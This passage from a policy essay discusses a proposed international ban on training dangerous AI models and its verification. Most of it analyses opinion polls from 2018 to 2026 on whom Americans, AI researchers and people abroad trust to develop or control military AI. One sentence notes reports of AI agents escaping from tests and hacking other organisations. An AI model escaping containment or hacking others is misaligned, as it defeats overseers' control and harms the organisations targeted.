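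Timing is crucial because training is much easier to police than use. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but can then run it on a few. Even if its owner later deleted the model, they might be unable to prove to a rival country that no copies remained. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. At the higher rate, a computing limit that was safe in January would be far too high by December.

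His definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models may already meet that definition. If they do, it is too late to prevent all training of dangerous models, though a halt could still stop the companies from going further.

Barnett accepts the usual objection that a country that stopped would lose to one that didn't, so he wants states to verify each other's compliance. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, because few governments would let a rival's inspectors in. But a ban that exempted armed forces would leave the most dangerous systems to commanders, with no companies left to compete with them or refuse their requests.

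Governments would also gain power from enforcing a ban, because they would know where the chips were and could switch off a data centre. This is a much safer power to give a president than command of a superintelligence, since it can only stop people from building something. However, a government that had gathered the chips in a few places could later use them for its own project. Stationing foreign inspectors permanently at the sites would make this harder to do in secret.

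## Whom the public and AI researchers trust

A national AI project, a partnership with allies or a ban on training would need voters to accept it and researchers to work under it. Since 2018, pollsters have asked both groups how much they trust armed forces, companies and governments with AI, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### The American public in 2018

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. They asked how much confidence people had in various institutions "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, in a separate question, to "manage the development and use of AI" in the same interests. Each person rated five randomly chosen institutions for each question. The table adds together those who had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence.

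| Institution | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | Not asked |
| US military | 49% | Not asked |
| Tech companies in general | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| An international research body, such as the physics laboratory CERN | 41% | 37% |
| A non-profit, such as OpenAI | 40% | Not asked |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| NATO | 30% | Not asked |
| US civilian or federal government | 30% | 27% |
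| United Nations | Not asked | 29% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

The military did well on the first question, but Zhang and Dafoe left it out of the second, so their survey can't show that Americans wanted officers to control AI. The military's five-point lead over tech companies could also be due to chance, because only about 600 to 800 people rated each institution, which gives each figure a margin of error of roughly four points.

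OpenAI scored lower partly because fewer people knew of it. About 23% of people had no opinion of a non-profit like OpenAI, compared with 12% for the military. The share with no confidence at all was about 14% for both.

Americans had far more confidence in the armed forces than in the civilian government that commands them. This weakens the argument that the military should control AI because the public trusts it, since the politicians whom people trusted less would make the final decisions.

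### The researchers in 2019

In 2019, Zhang, Dafoe and four colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the top machine-learning conferences. They asked how much the researchers trusted institutions to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest. This question combined two from the earlier survey.

The researchers trusted international and scientific organisations most. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. They disagreed with the public most sharply about the military, since the public had rated the American military about as highly as universities. The two groups agreed about Facebook.

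Part of the gap may come from who was surveyed. The researchers worked in many countries, while the public survey covered only Americans, most of whom think well of their armed forces. Some researchers worked for the companies they were rating. The researchers were surveyed a year after the protests at Google over Project Maven, when military work was contentious in the field. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less troubled by work on software for military logistics.

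AI researchers know more than the public about how models fail, so if they distrust military control because they think officers will trust a model too much, their doubts deserve weight. But they have no special knowledge of whether officers show restraint in war. Their views may also have changed since 2019. The petitions at Google and the briefs supporting Anthropic suggest that many researchers still distrust military control, but people who sign such documents are not a representative sample.

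### Polls during Anthropic's dispute

Several pollsters asked about military AI during Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the department's deadline. Morning Consult ran the survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, after the department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The table shows the share who took the companies' side on each question.

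| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government wants to use them differently (Morning Consult) | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses, and not have to give the military full access (Morning Consult) | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (Morning Consult, people aware of the dispute) | 50% | 57% | 39% |
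| The government should not use emergency laws to make AI companies comply (Morning Consult) | 45% | 57% | 29% |
| Anthropic is right, not Hegseth (Change Research) | 47% | 78% | 14% |

The same people answered the questions in the first, second and fourth rows on the same day, and Republican support for the companies fell from 65% to 29% across those questions. Agreeing that a company has responsibilities is easy because it takes nothing away from the military. The question about emergency laws concerns a dispute in which neither the company nor the government gives way, and 54% of Republicans supported compelling the company.

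Naming Hegseth seems to have divided people by party much more than the general questions did. Republicans in the Change Research poll sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, which contradicts the pollster's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines". The comparison with Morning Consult is imperfect because the two polls had different samples and the government had punished Anthropic in between. Change Research also told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant "to prevent misuse", which may have increased support for the company.

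Change Research also asked, more generally, what should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes. Of the respondents, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted the two sides to compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. Women were more likely than men to leave the decision to the company, by 48% to 36%. Voters from military families preferred Anthropic's position to Hegseth's by 44% to 35%, though most are presumably relatives of troops or veterans, not commanders.

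Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, polled 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March and found that 53% did not think the government should be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations. A larger share, 66%, did not think it should be able to do so to analyse citizens' personal data, including 52% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), based on a poll from 6 to 9 March, also found that more people supported limits on the military's use of AI tools than opposed them.

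Two of these four polls, ITIF's and Demand Progress's, had sponsors with a view on AI policy, but the results of all four were broadly consistent, with more Americans siding with the companies than with the government. The opinions were not firm, however. Morning Consult found that 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot, so many people were reacting to a pollster's short description.

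These polls also don't separate who should decide from what should be decided. Anthropic was refusing two uses that most people already disliked. In Morning Consult's poll, 79% wanted a human to always make the final decision before lethal force is used, and 54% thought AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous. A respondent could support Anthropic for those reasons without wanting companies to set limits in general. A fairer test would ask about a company that refused to help shoot down missiles aimed at an American city.

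### Building AI, managing it and deciding on its use

Someone might trust the army's engineers to build a secure system but want a civilian regulator to manage it and Congress to decide whether to use it in a war. Survey answers about only one of these roles therefore don't show whom people would choose for the others.

The 2018 and 2026 surveys don't show whether trust in the military fell, because people could express confidence in as many institutions as they liked in 2018 but could name only one as the most trusted in 2026. In 2018, 49% expressed confidence in the military. In 2026, Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, the military and AI companies tied at 14%, and 25% of people were not sure.

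Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows how much the wording of a question can change people's answers, even on the same subject. The poll asked 2,200 adults two questions between 6 and 8 March.

| Question | For human control | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should decisions about lethal force "involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems"? | 75% | 11% | 14% |
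| Should AI weapons "ever be allowed to decide on their own" when to take a life in war? | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Supporting human control meant agreeing with the first statement but disagreeing with the second, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them. The shares who agreed with each statement add up to more than 100%, so at least 4% of the sample must have agreed with both. Their answers may still be consistent, since a person might want human judgement as a rule but allow an exception for a ship under missile attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, chose the higher figure for its announcement, *New poll three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance*.

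Views of military AI may also reflect how people feel about AI in general. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults in March and found some scepticism about letting the military use AI to analyse intelligence. People who would not want AI to manage their money or drive their taxi were more likely to object. Their answers may therefore be weak evidence of whether they trust generals.

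### Low trust in companies and in politicians

Most people can reasonably want Amodei to be free to turn down a Pentagon contract without trusting him or wanting him to govern anything. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. By then the public had heard about AI agents escaping from tests and hacking other organisations, so trust may have been higher in March.

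Trust in politicians was no higher. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran* (2026) reported that 27% of Americans trusted President Trump to make the right decisions about nuclear weapons, and the same share trusted him to make the right decisions about using force abroad. These questions are about one president, but they come closer than any question about "the military" to measuring trust in the person who would decide how to use a powerful AI system in war.

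CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that two-thirds doubted the federal government would ensure that people used AI appropriately, though Republicans were split. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported in October that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Yet about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

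The most popular option is outside oversight of AI developers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac did not specify who would write the standards or what would happen if they conflicted with a military order, and support would probably fall if it did.

### Results from other countries

The University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* found similar trust in the armed forces. It surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, including China, Germany, India, Israel and the United States. Between 76% and 82% had confidence in their country's universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI for the public's benefit. People had the least confidence in governments and companies, and about a third had little or none in them.

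The gap in confidence between companies and defence organisations is smaller than it looks. If a third had low or no confidence in companies, up to two-thirds had at least some, compared with roughly four-fifths for defence organisations. The question also combined developing, using and governing AI, so the answers can't show which of these tasks people wanted armed forces to do. And the average across 17 countries hides large differences between defence organisations, such as whether an army answers to an elected parliament or a ruling party.

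Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) write in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that the survey dates from late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Their follow-up covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked each person about AI in general or about one of three non-military uses (generating content, health care or hiring) because attitudes can depend on the purpose.

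British survey results suggest that people can trust an institution without being comfortable with its use of AI. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Think Digital Partners, December 2025) reports that only 28% of respondents were comfortable with AI in defence, compared with 38% for the National Health Service. About half wanted the government to consult the public before introducing AI in public services. Only one in five would leave the decision to experts, a term that could mean developers, officers or civil servants.

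### What trust can show

Trust matters partly because people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike from someone they trust. A state AI project would also need researchers, and if they distrusted the military as much as they did in 2019, many might leave or refuse to join. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much damage a threat to leave can do. Zhang and Dafoe, in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite earlier research in which public trust in institutions helped shape how governments regulated new technologies.

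But trust is weak evidence about who would make good decisions. Most respondents have never seen a safety test or a target list, and the institutions they judge control much of the relevant information, such as the Pentagon's findings on the Minab school strike. People may therefore trust an institution that hides its mistakes more than one that admits them.

Institutions can also change after people have decided to trust them. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe accurately described OpenAI to respondents as a non-profit that sought to develop safe AI, and 40% had confidence in it. That figure does not measure confidence in the company OpenAI later became, which investors valued at hundreds of billions of dollars and which sold its models to the military.

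Being trusted also does not give anyone the right to decide. Trump has the legal authority to command the armed forces even though only 27% of people trust his judgement on using them, and Anthropic gained no right to make national policy when more voters preferred its position to Hegseth's. Voters who gave Change Research their own answer often called for Congress to oversee military AI instead. If Congress set legal limits, companies and commanders would have to follow the same rules regardless of their popularity.
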